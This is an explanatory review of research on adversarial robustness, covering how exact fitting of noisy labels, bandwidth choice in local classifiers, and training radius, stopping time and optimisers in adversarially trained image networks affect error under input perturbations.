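With noisy labels, an exact fit can be far more vulnerable to perturbed inputs. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study *benign overfitting*, where a linear model fits noisy labels exactly but its standard risk, measured against the noise-free pattern, still approaches zero as the data grow. They prove that, unless the label noise is very small, the adversarial risk of the minimum-norm model grows without limit in this setting for any fixed positive perturbation radius.

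A small calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose there are 100 training cases with label noise of variance 1. The model has a few useful inputs and 10,000 nuisance inputs, each with variance 0.0001 and no effect on the label. To fit the labels exactly, the model uses the nuisance inputs to reproduce the noise. Because these inputs vary so little, it needs large coefficients, whose squares sum to about 100.

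On a new clean case, these coefficients add only 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 to the expected squared error. But an adversary isn't limited to the inputs' natural variation. A shift of length 0.1 along the nuisance coefficients moves the prediction by 0.1 × 10 = 1, which adds at least 1 to that error. The shift is a tenth as long as the nuisance part of a typical input, which has length 1. With ten times as many cases and nuisance inputs, and the same total nuisance variance, the coefficients still add 0.01 on a clean case, but the same shift adds at least 10.

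### When no single penalty is enough

In the example, a ridge penalty of λ = 0.09 shrinks the squared length of the nuisance coefficients from about 100 to 1. If the useful inputs have variance 1, the same penalty shrinks their coefficients by only 9% and the model misses less than 1% of the signal's variance, so both risks are small.

Now suppose the useful input has variance 0.1 and a correspondingly larger coefficient. The model keeps 91% of this coefficient at λ = 0. At λ = 0.09, a penalty strong enough to suppress the noise, it keeps only half and misses a quarter of the signal's variance.

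Hao and Zhang prove that in a broad class of problems no λ avoids this conflict. Their theorem assumes benign overfitting, along with three further conditions:

- The variances of the inputs decline slowly from one direction to the next.
- The true coefficients also decline slowly, so a real part of the signal lies along low-variance directions.
- The label noise is large enough to matter but does not swamp the signal.

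As the amount of training data grows, every λ then either lets the adversarial risk grow without limit or makes the standard risk much larger than it is at λ = 0. In the second case, the standard risk could still approach zero, but more slowly than it does at λ = 0.

Some exceptions to these conditions make it easier to combine accuracy with robustness. If the variances or the true coefficients fall quickly, a model that uses only the first few directions can be both accurate and robust, although Hao and Zhang point out that in practice the analyst may not know how many directions to keep. If the true coefficient vector is very short, a heavier penalty lowers adversarial risk without slowing the fall in standard risk. Hao and Zhang also extend their first result, that the adversarial risk of the exact fit grows, to very wide two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values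 during training.

### Is an exact fit safe without label noise?

Hao and Zhang remark that an exact fit is always robust if the labels contain no noise. Donhauser and colleagues prove that a positive penalty improves robustness even then. They use a different standard of robustness from Hao and Zhang.

Without noise, the minimum-norm model is a projection of w₀, so its coefficient vector cannot be longer than w₀. An attack therefore cannot move the model's predictions further than it could move the true model's, and the adversarial risk stays bounded. Hao and Zhang use "robust" in this sense, which doesn't imply that the model has the lowest possible adversarial risk. Hao and Zhang describe the effect in Donhauser and colleagues' work as mild, which agrees with the drop from 0.766 to 0.746.

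The different adversaries do not explain the disagreement. Hao and Zhang let the attacker shift inputs in any direction, including along w₀. In the example with two coefficients per case and ε = 0.4, this stronger attacker raises the adversarial risk of the exact fit to 0.899. The best penalty, about 0.55, lowers it to 0.844, a reduction of 6%. So even by Hao and Zhang's measure, a positive penalty helps when there is no label noise, although the risk is finite without one.

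### A limit for every exact fit

Peng and Yang (2026) show in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that, when labels are noisy, no other exact fit is safer than the minimum-norm model. They let the true pattern be any sufficiently smooth function, and require only that the fitting method's predictions match every training label to within a tolerance t.

The core of the argument is short. An interpolating model returns the noisy label at each training input. An adversary who finds a training input within distance ε of a new input can move the new input there, and the model then repeats that label's noise. If several training inputs are within reach, the adversary picks the one with the largest noise. When the true function is zero everywhere, the adversarial risk is therefore at least the average of

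the largest (|eᵢ| − t)² among the training inputs within reach,

where eᵢ is the noise in label i, and noise smaller than t counts as zero. Peng and Yang show that this cost comes on top of the error that every method must accept. For true functions with a smoothness of β ≥ 1, that unavoidable error is of order ε² + n^(−2β/(2β+d)). They also construct interpolating models that reach the combined bound, up to constant factors.

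The simplest construction starts from a good smooth fit and changes its value only at the training inputs, so that it matches the labels there. A new clean input almost never coincides with a training input, so the standard risk stays the same. But an adversary can move inputs onto those points, so an exact fit can have the best possible standard risk and still fail under attack.

The extra error depends heavily on t, the largest gap allowed between the model's predictions and the training labels. It disappears if t is above a certain multiple of √(log n). For normally distributed noise, this threshold is roughly the size of the largest noise term in the training set, so such a model need not reproduce any of the noise. If t is no larger than a fixed multiple of σ, the extra error is severe. This result applies to any neural network that fits every label this closely, whatever its architecture.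 But it is a worst-case result over all smooth functions, and it does not cover networks that stop well short of an exact fit.

### How more data can hurt

The number of training inputs within an attacker's reach is proportional to nε^d, so it grows with the sample size. If there is one input variable, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an attacker can shift it by 0.01, then with 100 cases about two training inputs are within reach on average, and the expected largest squared noise among them is about 1.5σ². With 10,000 cases, about 200 are within reach, and the expected largest squared noise rises to about 9σ². Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. Once nε^d is well above log n, the risk of any exact fit grows like log(nε^d), and the model eventually does worse than one that always predicts zero.

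Extra dimensions weaken the effect because they spread the training inputs out. If 10,000 training inputs fill a unit cube evenly and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, about 2,000 of them are within reach in one dimension, but in five dimensions only about three are.

Peng and Yang compared six methods on simulated data with a single input between −2 and 2 and noise of variance 0.5. They measured error against the noise-free curve and took the median of 100 repetitions. With 80 training cases and the true curve x³ − x, they found:

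| Method | Largest gap from a training label | Error without attack | Error at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | No limit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, altered at the training inputs | 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, altered at the training inputs | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular kernel | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest training case | 0 | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm neural network | 0 | 0.823 | 2.639 |

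A local polynomial fits a smooth curve to the training cases near each new input. The singular kernel also relies on nearby cases, but it gives unlimited weight to a training case at zero distance, so it passes through every label. The two methods are almost equally good on clean inputs, but under attack the singular kernel's error is five times as large. The first three rows give the cleanest comparison because their methods differ only at the training inputs.

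For the curve x + cos(3x) and ε = 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 cases lowered the local polynomial's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular kernel's from 1.233 to 2.246. With 80 cases, an attacker can reach about four training inputs, and the expected largest squared noise among their labels is about 1.2. With 300 cases, these figures rise to about 15 inputs and 2.2. The noise in nearby labels therefore accounts for nearly all of the singular kernel's error.

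### Early stopping on the Auto MPG data

Peng and Yang also tested a neural network on the Auto MPG data, which record the fuel economy and other features of 392 cars. For each of 100 random splits, they trained it on 300 cars and tested it on the other 92. The network had three hidden layers with 512, 256 and 128 units, and trained for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). In one version, its only inputs were weight and horsepower, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the attacker could change each by up to 0.1.

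| Epoch | Median standard error on test cars | Median error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.595 | 1.313 |
| 1,000 | 0.681 | 3.042 |

As the training error fell, the error on clean inputs rose by 14%, while the error under attack more than doubled. The later figures have sampling uncertainties of 0.253 and 1.213, so the exact size of the difference is unclear. With seven features as inputs, both kinds of error were lower, and the error under attack grew less relative to the clean error, which fits the theory's prediction about dimension.

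With two inputs, the median clean error was lowest at epoch 30 and the median error under attack at epoch 20. Peng and Yang found that the best epoch for each of the 100 splits tended to come considerably earlier under attack. This shift towards stronger regularisation matches the move from λ = 0 to λ = 0.2 in ridge regression. An analyst who picks the stopping time by clean test error would train this network for too long to minimise its error under attack.

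## Choosing the bandwidth of a local classifier under attack

A *local classifier* predicts a new input's label from the training cases around it, usually more than one. The width of that neighbourhood, the *bandwidth* h, is the counterpart of the penalty λ. A wide neighbourhood averages many labels, which lowers variance, but it also blurs real changes in the pattern, which adds bias. Copying the label of the single nearest training case gave large errors in Peng and Yang's simulations, with or without an attack.

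Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1. On clean inputs, no classifier has a lower expected error than the *Bayes classifier*, which predicts 1 wherever η(x) is at least ½. A local classifier estimates η(x) from the labels of training inputs near x and applies the same cut-off. With 1,000 training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a neighbourhood of width 0.1 contains about 100 of them, so their average label has a standard error of at most 0.05.

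The bias depends on how smooth η is. If its smoothness β is at most 1, η changes by at most a constant times t^β over a distance t. Higher values of β also restrict its derivatives. The bias is then of order h^β and the standard error of order 1/√(nh^d). The two are equal in order at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), which is 0.1 for β = 1, d = 1 and n = 1,000.

### What an attack adds

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, work out how this bandwidth should change when an attacker can move each new input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. They measure adversarial excess risk, the error rate under attack minus the Bayes classifier's error rate on clean inputs. Standard excess risk is the same difference without the attack.

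An input is *susceptible* if the classifier predicts a different label somewhere within distance ε of it. Let S be the probability that a new input is susceptible. For every classifier and every distribution of the data,

½ (standard excess risk + S) ≤ adversarial excess risk ≤ standard excess risk + S.

The proof goes input by input. If an input is not susceptible, the attack cannot change the prediction, so the two excess risks are equal. If it is susceptible, the attacker can choose the prediction and so can always cause an error. Suppose η = 0.8 at a susceptible input. The Bayes classifier is wrong 20% of the time, so the adversarial excess is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The sum is the standard excess plus 1, because the input is susceptible. If the clean prediction is 1, the standard excess is 0 and the sum is 1. If it is 0, the standard excess is 0.6 and the sum is 1.6, twice the adversarial excess.

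TRADES, a training method discussed below, is based on an exact split of robust error that counts only the susceptible inputs the classifier gets right. S counts all susceptible inputs, so it depends on the classifier's boundaries and on where inputs fall, but not on the labels.

### Small islands of the other label

When there is a single, uniformly distributed input, each boundary between predicted labels makes an interval of width 2ε susceptible. A classifier that predicts one label in many small regions surrounded by the other therefore has a large S, even if those regions cover little of the input range.

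Some islands are products of label noise. Where η = 0.8 throughout an area, a majority vote among the three nearest cases gives the wrong label for about 10% of inputs. More data does not reduce this share, but it makes the islands smaller and closer together, until an attacker can reach one from almost any input. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017), prove that voting among a fixed number of neighbours is inherently non-robust under certain regularity conditions. Its clean accuracy can still be high. Where the best possible accuracy is 90%, the single nearest neighbour approaches 82%. The paper treats neighbourhoods of at least order √(dn log n) cases separately because the robustness of voting is different there. Ignoring constants, that is about 83 cases when n = 1,000 and d = 1. With 100 voters and η = 0.8, the majority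 is almost never wrong.

Other islands are real, but removing them can still reduce the adversarial risk. Suppose η is 0.6 inside an island of width 0.01 and 0.4 around it, and ε = 0.02. A classifier that keeps the island makes no avoidable errors on clean inputs, but the island and a strip of 0.02 on either side are susceptible. Each of these inputs has an adversarial excess of 0.6, for a total of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. A classifier that ignores the island has an excess of 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, with or without the attack.

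The trade-off changes for wider islands. A smooth η cannot rise far above ½ within a narrow island, so for β up to 1 its height above ½ is at most of order h^β on an island of width h. Ignoring the island then adds about width times height, or h^(β+1), to the risk, while keeping it adds an amount of order ε. These amounts are equal at h = ε^(1/(β+1)). A bandwidth of this size averages away the narrower islands and keeps the wider ones.

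### The bandwidth rule

Zhang and colleagues arrive at a bandwidth of order

max(n^(−1/(2β+d)), ε^(1/(β+1))).

Ignoring constants, the rule gives these values for β = 1, d = 1 and n = 1,000. The last column is the corresponding choice for regression.

| Radius ε | Bandwidth, classification | Bandwidth, regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

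The bandwidth needs no change for attacks below about 0.01, and it doubles to 0.2 for an attack of 0.04. With a million cases, the clean bandwidth falls to 0.01, so attacks above 0.0001 require more smoothing. The bandwidth at ε = 0.04 is still 0.2 because, as in ridge regression with noisy inputs, more data removes the need to smooth for variance but not for the disturbance.

The rule assumes clean training data and inputs that fill the unit cube without large gaps or concentrations. It also assumes that η is rarely near ½, in the sense that the probability of η being within t of ½ is at most a constant times t^α, for some *margin exponent* α. The theory covers cases where αβ ≤ d and α·min(β, 1) ≤ 1. The classifier divides the cube into cells of width h and fits a polynomial to the labels in each.

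Under these conditions, no other method can lower the worst-case adversarial excess risk by more than a constant factor. Part of that risk would remain even if η were known exactly. When αβ is below 1, this part is of order ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), or ε^0.75 for β = 1 and α = ½.

If η is rougher in some directions than in others, each direction needs its own bandwidth. For example, if β is ½ along one input and 1 along another, an attack of 0.008 requires bandwidths of about 0.04 and 0.2 respectively, as long as the sample is large enough for the attack to determine them. The damage's order of magnitude depends only on the roughest direction, so extra smoothness in other directions reduces only the estimation error.

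### Why regression and random noise need less smoothing

Peng and Yang (2025) prove in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* that a bandwidth of order max(n^(−1/(2β+d)), ε) is enough in regression. They bound the squared error under attack by twice the sum of the largest squared error of the fit within the attacker's reach and the largest squared change in the true function over the same range. The bandwidth affects only the error of the fit. A spurious bump of height 0.01 moves a regression prediction by 0.01, but in a classifier it can push the estimate past ½ and reverse the label.

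Modest random noise is not a reason to widen the neighbourhood either. Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, study a vote among the k nearest neighbours when each new input moves a distance ω in a random direction. For a smooth η, the excess error has a squared bias of order (k/n)^(4/d), a variance of order 1/k, and a noise term of order ω² that does not depend on k. The best k for clean inputs, of order n^(4/(d+4)), is therefore still a good choice. With n = 1,000 and d = 1, this is about 250 neighbours, and noise well below 0.06 has almost no effect.

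They also describe a trade-off in which a well-tuned k is more sensitive to noise than a badly tuned one. But the noise adds about the same error at every k. A badly tuned classifier looks less sensitive only because its error is higher even without noise.

Adding the same noise to the training inputs does not help at modest noise levels. In ridge regression, any noise on new inputs raises the best penalty. The local classifier behaves differently because its neighbourhood average is already nearly flat over the short distances that modest noise moves an input.

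Xing and colleagues find that an attack does damage of the same order as random noise once ω is large enough to matter. But Zhang and colleagues point out that this attack depends on the true η, not on the fitted classifier. It therefore cannot target islands that label noise created.

More smoothing is not always safer for other methods that use distances between inputs, either. A kernel machine adds up bumps centred on the training cases and fits their heights jointly. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Han and Rubinstein on classifiers of this type with Gaussian bumps, where carefully making the kernel less smooth substantially increased robustness to attack. The bandwidth rule applies to classifiers that fit labels separately within each neighbourhood.

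### Selecting the bandwidth by error under attack

An analyst rarely knows β, so Zhang and colleagues provide a method, ALPHA, that chooses the bandwidth from the data. ALPHA sets aside about n/log n cases, or 67 out of 400, and fits the classifier to the rest at bandwidths of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, none narrower than ε. It keeps the bandwidth with the fewest errors under attack on the cases set aside. It repeats this on other random splits, for a total of 11 in the experiments, and takes a majority vote. If αβ is below d, the risk is of the same order as it would be if β were known and the best bandwidth were used.

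To test whether the attack matters at the selection stage, they simulated 400 cases with one evenly spread input and

η(x) = ½ + ¼(2x − 1)|2x − 1|.

They selected one bandwidth by error under attack and another by error on clean inputs, at attack radii from 0 to 0.08, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The advantage of selecting under attack grew with the radius. The standard excess risk of the bandwidth selected this way rose only modestly, and only at the larger radii. When the bandwidth was selected on clean inputs, the share of susceptible inputs rose sharply.

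Clean validation does so badly here because of the shape of η. Between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, η stays within 0.01 of ½, so the labels are nearly random and false islands form easily. Predicting the wrong label everywhere from 0.5 to 0.6 would add only 0.0007 to the standard risk, which is far too little to detect with 67 validation cases. But at ε = 0.08, one extra boundary can make up to 16% of all inputs susceptible.

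In the same example, ignoring the inputs becomes best once the attack is strong enough. At ε = 0.08, the Bayes classifier, whose only boundary is at ½, has an adversarial excess risk of 0.080. Always predicting the same label has an excess risk of 0.083 at any radius, so it would do better under a slightly stronger attack. This constant prediction corresponds to the zero predictor in linear regression, and an unlimited bandwidth is then the right choice.

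In a simulation with two input variables, η alternated between high and low in five stripes along the first variable and changed gradually along the second. Choosing a separate bandwidth for each variable clearly reduced adversarial risk at small radii, at sample sizes of 200, 400 and 600. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At ε = 0.08, the four boundaries between the true stripes make 64% of inputs susceptible, so a classifier gains little by locating them precisely.

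The remaining test used three measurements of the cell nuclei in each of 569 breast tumours, 212 of them malignant. Zhang and colleagues converted each measurement to a rank between 0 and 1 and trained five methods for an attack radius of 0.08. They averaged the test error over 100 random splits and 17 attack radii from 0 to 0.08.

| Method | Average test error |
|---|---|
| ALPHA | 6.35% |
| Neural network with adversarial training | 6.79% |
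| Neural network with TRADES | 7.01% |
| k nearest neighbours after adversarial pruning | 8.92% |
| Robust nearest neighbour | 9.61% |

Each test set had about 114 tumours, so the gap between ALPHA and the adversarially trained network was about half a tumour per test set. ALPHA's lead over the two nearest-neighbour methods was larger and held at every radius. It did better than the networks mainly at the larger radii. In a separate simulation with striped labels, it led the networks at small and moderate radii, so the comparison with neural networks depends on the problem.

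### The cost in standard risk

When a wider bandwidth removes real islands, the classifier becomes less accurate on clean inputs. Zhang and colleagues derive the lowest worst-case adversarial excess risk a classifier can achieve when its standard excess risk must stay within a given limit. Their result covers β up to 1 and αβ below 1.

Suppose β = 1, α = ½ and ε = 0.01, with one input variable and a million training cases. Ignoring constants, a bandwidth of h gives a standard excess risk of h^1.5 and a susceptible share of 0.01/√h.

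| Bandwidth h | Standard excess risk | Susceptible share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.145 |

The sum is U-shaped. The best bandwidth for clean inputs is 0.01, but the rule for this attack gives 0.1, which is near the flat bottom of the curve. A more exact answer would require knowing the constants.

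The budget matters most between 0.001 and 0.032, where multiplying it by eight halves the damage from the attack. Raising it above 0.032 doesn't help further, because more smoothing would do more harm than good. With more data the budget could go below 0.001, but the damage would stay near 0.1. Narrowing the bandwidth below the attack radius adds few susceptible inputs, because the attacker can already reach a boundary from most inputs where η is close to ½.

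For a wide range of radii, a classifier with the best possible order of standard risk therefore cannot also have the best order of adversarial risk. In the table, the sum at the best bandwidth for clean inputs is about 1.6 times the sum at the rule's bandwidth. If the radius shrinks as n^(−1/2), the ratio between the two adversarial risks grows only as n^(1/24), which is 1.8 at a million cases. These are worst-case results, and in the simulation with a single boundary the extra standard risk was small.

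Another simulation shows the trade-off, using 3,000 cases and an η with two real islands, each about 0.10 wide, centred at 0.5 and 0.75. From a set of fitted classifiers, Zhang and colleagues picked the one with the lowest true adversarial risk within each standard-risk budget from 0.02 to 0.10. As the budget grew, adversarial risk stayed level, fell and then levelled off. The fall follows from the formula for η. Ignoring one island adds 0.016 to standard risk and ignoring the other adds 0.032, so a small budget does not allow ignoring both. Keeping either one makes 16% of inputs susceptible at ε = 0.04, which adds at least 0.08 to adversarial risk.

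### Random shifts of the training distribution

A wider bandwidth also helps when the whole training set comes from a slightly wrong distribution. For example, one day's flight records reflect that day's weather, and collecting more flights from the same day does not average out the weather's effect. Lyubarskaja and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Random Unbiased Perturbations in Nonparametric Regression*, study such shifts, which change the average label at each input but cancel out over many data sets.

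Such a shift acts as extra variance. Let s be its strength, which combines the size of the shifts with how strongly they are correlated across inputs. With one input, the expected squared error of a local polynomial fit is at most about

C₁h^(2β) + C₂(1/n + s)/h,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The shift enters exactly as a smaller sample would, with an effective size of n/(1 + ns), and the best bandwidth is of order (1/n + s)^(1/(2β+1)). For n = 1,000, β = 1 and s = 0.007, the effective sample size is 125 and the bandwidth doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Even unlimited data from the same day would be worth only about 143 cases.

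The derivation assumes evenly spread inputs and shifts that are correlated only over distances shorter than the bandwidth. In simulations with a sine curve and 100 random shifts, the best bandwidth rose with the strength of the shift. Once 1/n was below s, the best bandwidth no longer shrank as the sample size n grew.

Randomly chosen validation cases share the shift of the training data, so validating on them misses this source of error and favours too narrow a bandwidth. Lyubarskaja and Rothenhäusler recommend holding out whole days, regions or hospitals instead.

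## Training radius, stopping time and weight decay in image classifiers

A local classifier has one main setting, its bandwidth, while an adversarially trained neural network has at least three settings that regularise it: the radius of the training attacks, the number of epochs, and *weight decay*, the network version of the ridge penalty. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck.

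### Adversarial training step by step

For a linear model, a formula gives the worst shift of each input. A network's output is not linear in its input, so training has to search for a damaging shift. The standard search is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. With a cap of ε on the change to each pixel value, training repeats these steps for one small batch of images after another:

1. Add a random shift within the cap to each image.
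2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its signs give the direction in which each value must move to raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in that direction, and cut any total change larger than ε back to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times in all.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss on the shifted images with respect to the network's weights, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

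Pixel values run from 0 to 255. The usual radius on CIFAR-10 is 8 of these units, written 8/255, with search steps of 2/255. If a pixel starts with a shift of +3 and the gradient's sign stays positive, the shift grows to 5, then 7, then stops at the radius of 8. Each weight update makes the old shifts out of date, so the search has to start again for each batch. With ten search steps, an update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

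PGD's search can miss the worst shift, so it may overestimate robust accuracy. *AutoAttack*, which combines four attacks, usually gives a lower figure.

### Bias and variance as the training radius grows

In *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0 to 20/255. Measuring variance requires networks trained on different samples, so they split the training images in half and trained one network on each half.

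A network's output is a list of ten class probabilities, and the target list has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, one network gives cat a probability of 0.9 and dog 0.1, while the other gives each 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The estimate of the variance is half the squared distance between the two outputs, or 0.16, and the remaining 0.10 is the squared bias. Yu and colleagues average such estimates over the test images. Their results are for networks trained on 25,000 of the full 50,000 images.

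On clean test images, squared bias rose steadily with the training radius and made up most of the risk. Variance rose and then fell, peaking near the radius at which the network could no longer fit its shifted training images, meaning that its training error under attack exceeded 2%. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, on ten ImageNet classes, and with a Euclidean cap on the shifts.

In ridge regression, by contrast, variance always falls as λ increases. Yu and colleagues connect the difference to double descent. When a network becomes narrower, its variance also peaks near the point where it can only just fit its training data. Increasing the radius has a similar effect to narrowing the network, because it makes the same data harder to fit. Variance falls as the radius increases, as it does with a ridge penalty, only beyond the peak.

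A popular explanation for the errors of adversarially trained networks is that the class boundary has to weave around a small box of possible shifts at each training image, which makes it jagged and dependent on the sample. Yu and colleagues tested this on simulated data. With two inputs and 20 training cases, variance kept rising with the radius, as the explanation predicts. With 20 inputs and 200 cases, variance rose and then fell, as it does for photographs, so a two-dimensional picture is misleading here.

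Adversarially trained logistic regression with 100 inputs and 100 cases also had a variance peak near the limit of exact fitting, so the peak doesn't require a deep network. It doesn't require an adversary either, because adding fresh random noise to the CIFAR-10 images in every batch also produced it. Adding noise only once, before training, made both squared bias and variance rise throughout.

Clean error grows with the radius and has no second minimum, because squared bias dominates the peak in variance. Squared bias is large even at radii where the network fits every shifted training image. An exact fit usually goes with low bias and high variance, so adversarial training must restrain the network in some way that training error does not measure.

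### Stronger attacks and corrupted images

The curves change shape when the test images are disturbed as well:

| Test images | Squared bias as the training radius grows | Variance as the training radius grows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Rises | Rises, then falls |
| Under strong attack | Falls | Falls |
| With common corruptions | Falls, then rises | Has two dips |

For the second row, Yu and colleagues applied the decomposition to the networks' outputs on attacked images. The squared bias and variance then include the damage done by the attack, which the ridge formulas count separately as perturbation error. If an attack makes both networks call the cat a dog, their average prediction is wrong, so the damage counts as squared bias. Training at a larger radius prevents more of these shared errors, so the squared bias curve turns downward. Against a strong attack, more regularisation of this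 kind lowered both squared bias and variance across the radii they tested.

The third row comes from CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity. A small training radius gave lower squared bias and lower variance than ordinary training, but a large one raised the squared bias again. The best radius for this milder, less targeted disturbance is small but not zero.

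### Robust accuracy peaks during training

Many practitioners train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because test error usually keeps falling or levels off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training this long reduces robust accuracy in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 they trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut and then declined, although accuracy on attacked training images kept improving. They call this *robust overfitting*.

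| Data | Radius ε | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, same best epoch | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from further training of a published network and fluctuate a lot between epochs. On the other three data sets, clean accuracy rises slightly while robust accuracy falls by about seven or eight percentage points, so an analyst who monitored only clean accuracy would see no reason to stop training. The error under attack on the Auto MPG data also rose late in training, but in that case an analyst could have seen some warning in the clean error.

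Robust overfitting differs from *catastrophic overfitting*, a sudden collapse that can occur when training replaces the ten search steps with a single large one. The network then resists only the weak single-step attack. A stronger attack on the training images exposes this failure, whereas robust overfitting doesn't show up on those images.

Rice and colleagues also varied the width of the network. Wider networks reached a higher peak robust accuracy during training, but training too long lowered robust accuracy at every width. Stopping time and network size are therefore not interchangeable measures of complexity. Smoother learning rate schedules did not prevent the decline, and they lowered the peak robust accuracy.

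The simplest remedy is to stop training at the right epoch. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for an 18-layer network and kept the version that classified them most accurately under attack. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best epoch in hindsight. Several other remedies, each at its best setting but without early stopping, gave lower robust accuracy at the end of training: 44.8% with a squared penalty on the weights, 51.2% with part of each training image masked, and 50.9% with pairs of images blended.

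Adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier improved on early stopping alone, raising robust accuracy to 59.8% at the best epoch. Yu and colleagues found a reason for this difference. In their experiments, stopping at epoch 100 lowered variance, the smaller part of the risk, but slightly raised squared bias. Extra unlabelled images lowered both. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reviews experiments with large synthetic data sets in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grew with data and network size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

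### Explanations for the decline

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) confirms the decline and attributes it to features that classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help to distinguish a truck from a frog, but they also raise the network's score for "car". Early in training, both shared and class-specific features reduce the loss. Once the loss is small, the score that wheels give to the wrong class becomes an obstacle to reducing the loss further, and training reduces the network's reliance on wheels. The network then lacks evidence it needs to classify new images under attack.

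To test this, they scored the similarity between the features a network uses for different classes. A higher score means the network relies more on shared features.

| Training radius | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Sharing score, best | Sharing score, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 17.5 | 8.4 |

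The decline is slight at a radius of 2/255, largest at 8/255 and smaller beyond that. Wei and colleagues argue that at very large radii the network never learns many shared features, so it has fewer to lose. The scores alone cannot establish cause, since anything else that changes late in training would also accompany the decline. Two further results support the explanation. They prove that, in a simplified three-class model, training above a certain radius gives shared features no weight, although giving them some would improve robust accuracy. When a second network supplies graded labels, which give related classes some probability, both the sharing score and robust accuracy fall much less.

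Another explanation is that the network memorises noise. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows test images that a network classified correctly under attack at its best epoch but not at its last. The network still labels most of them correctly when they are clean, but its accuracy on them drops sharply as the attack grows. It has kept the useful features but lost its safety margin, probably because it has also memorised noise that an attacker can exploit. This resembles regression models that fit noisy labels exactly, which can look harmless on clean inputs. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) similarly attributes the decline to sampling error, and finds that training against an adversary who shifts the whole distribution does not remove it.

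The two accounts are compatible, because a network can drop shared features and memorise individual images at the same time. The choice of training images may matter too. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that adding more hard examples to adversarial training lowers both clean and robust accuracy on normal examples.

### Does the best stopping time depend on the optimiser?

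An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared four optimisers on CIFAR-10, training a 34-layer network for 100 epochs with a radius of 8/255.

| Optimiser | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Clean accuracy, best | Clean accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD (the standard method) | 44.1% | 37.2% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
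| AdamW | 42.5% | 41.4% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Muon | 46.7% | 43.8% | 83.2% | 86.0% |
| SAM | 46.1% | 46.2% | 80.5% | 81.8% |

Only SAM, short for sharpness-aware minimisation, avoided the decline. Before each update, it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient at that point for the update. This favours weights that still fit well after small changes. SAM's robust accuracy also held steady on a vision transformer, while SGD's fell from 31.0% to 26.2% and Muon's from 30.4% to 19.9%. So a regulariser that acts on the weights can remove the peak in the middle of training. However, SAM needs two gradient computations per update, and its best robust accuracy on the transformer was lower than SGD's or Muon's.

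On ImageNet, where Yan and colleagues did not test SAM, robust accuracy with SGD fell from 22.2% to 8.4%. They still recommend early stopping for both SGD and Muon.

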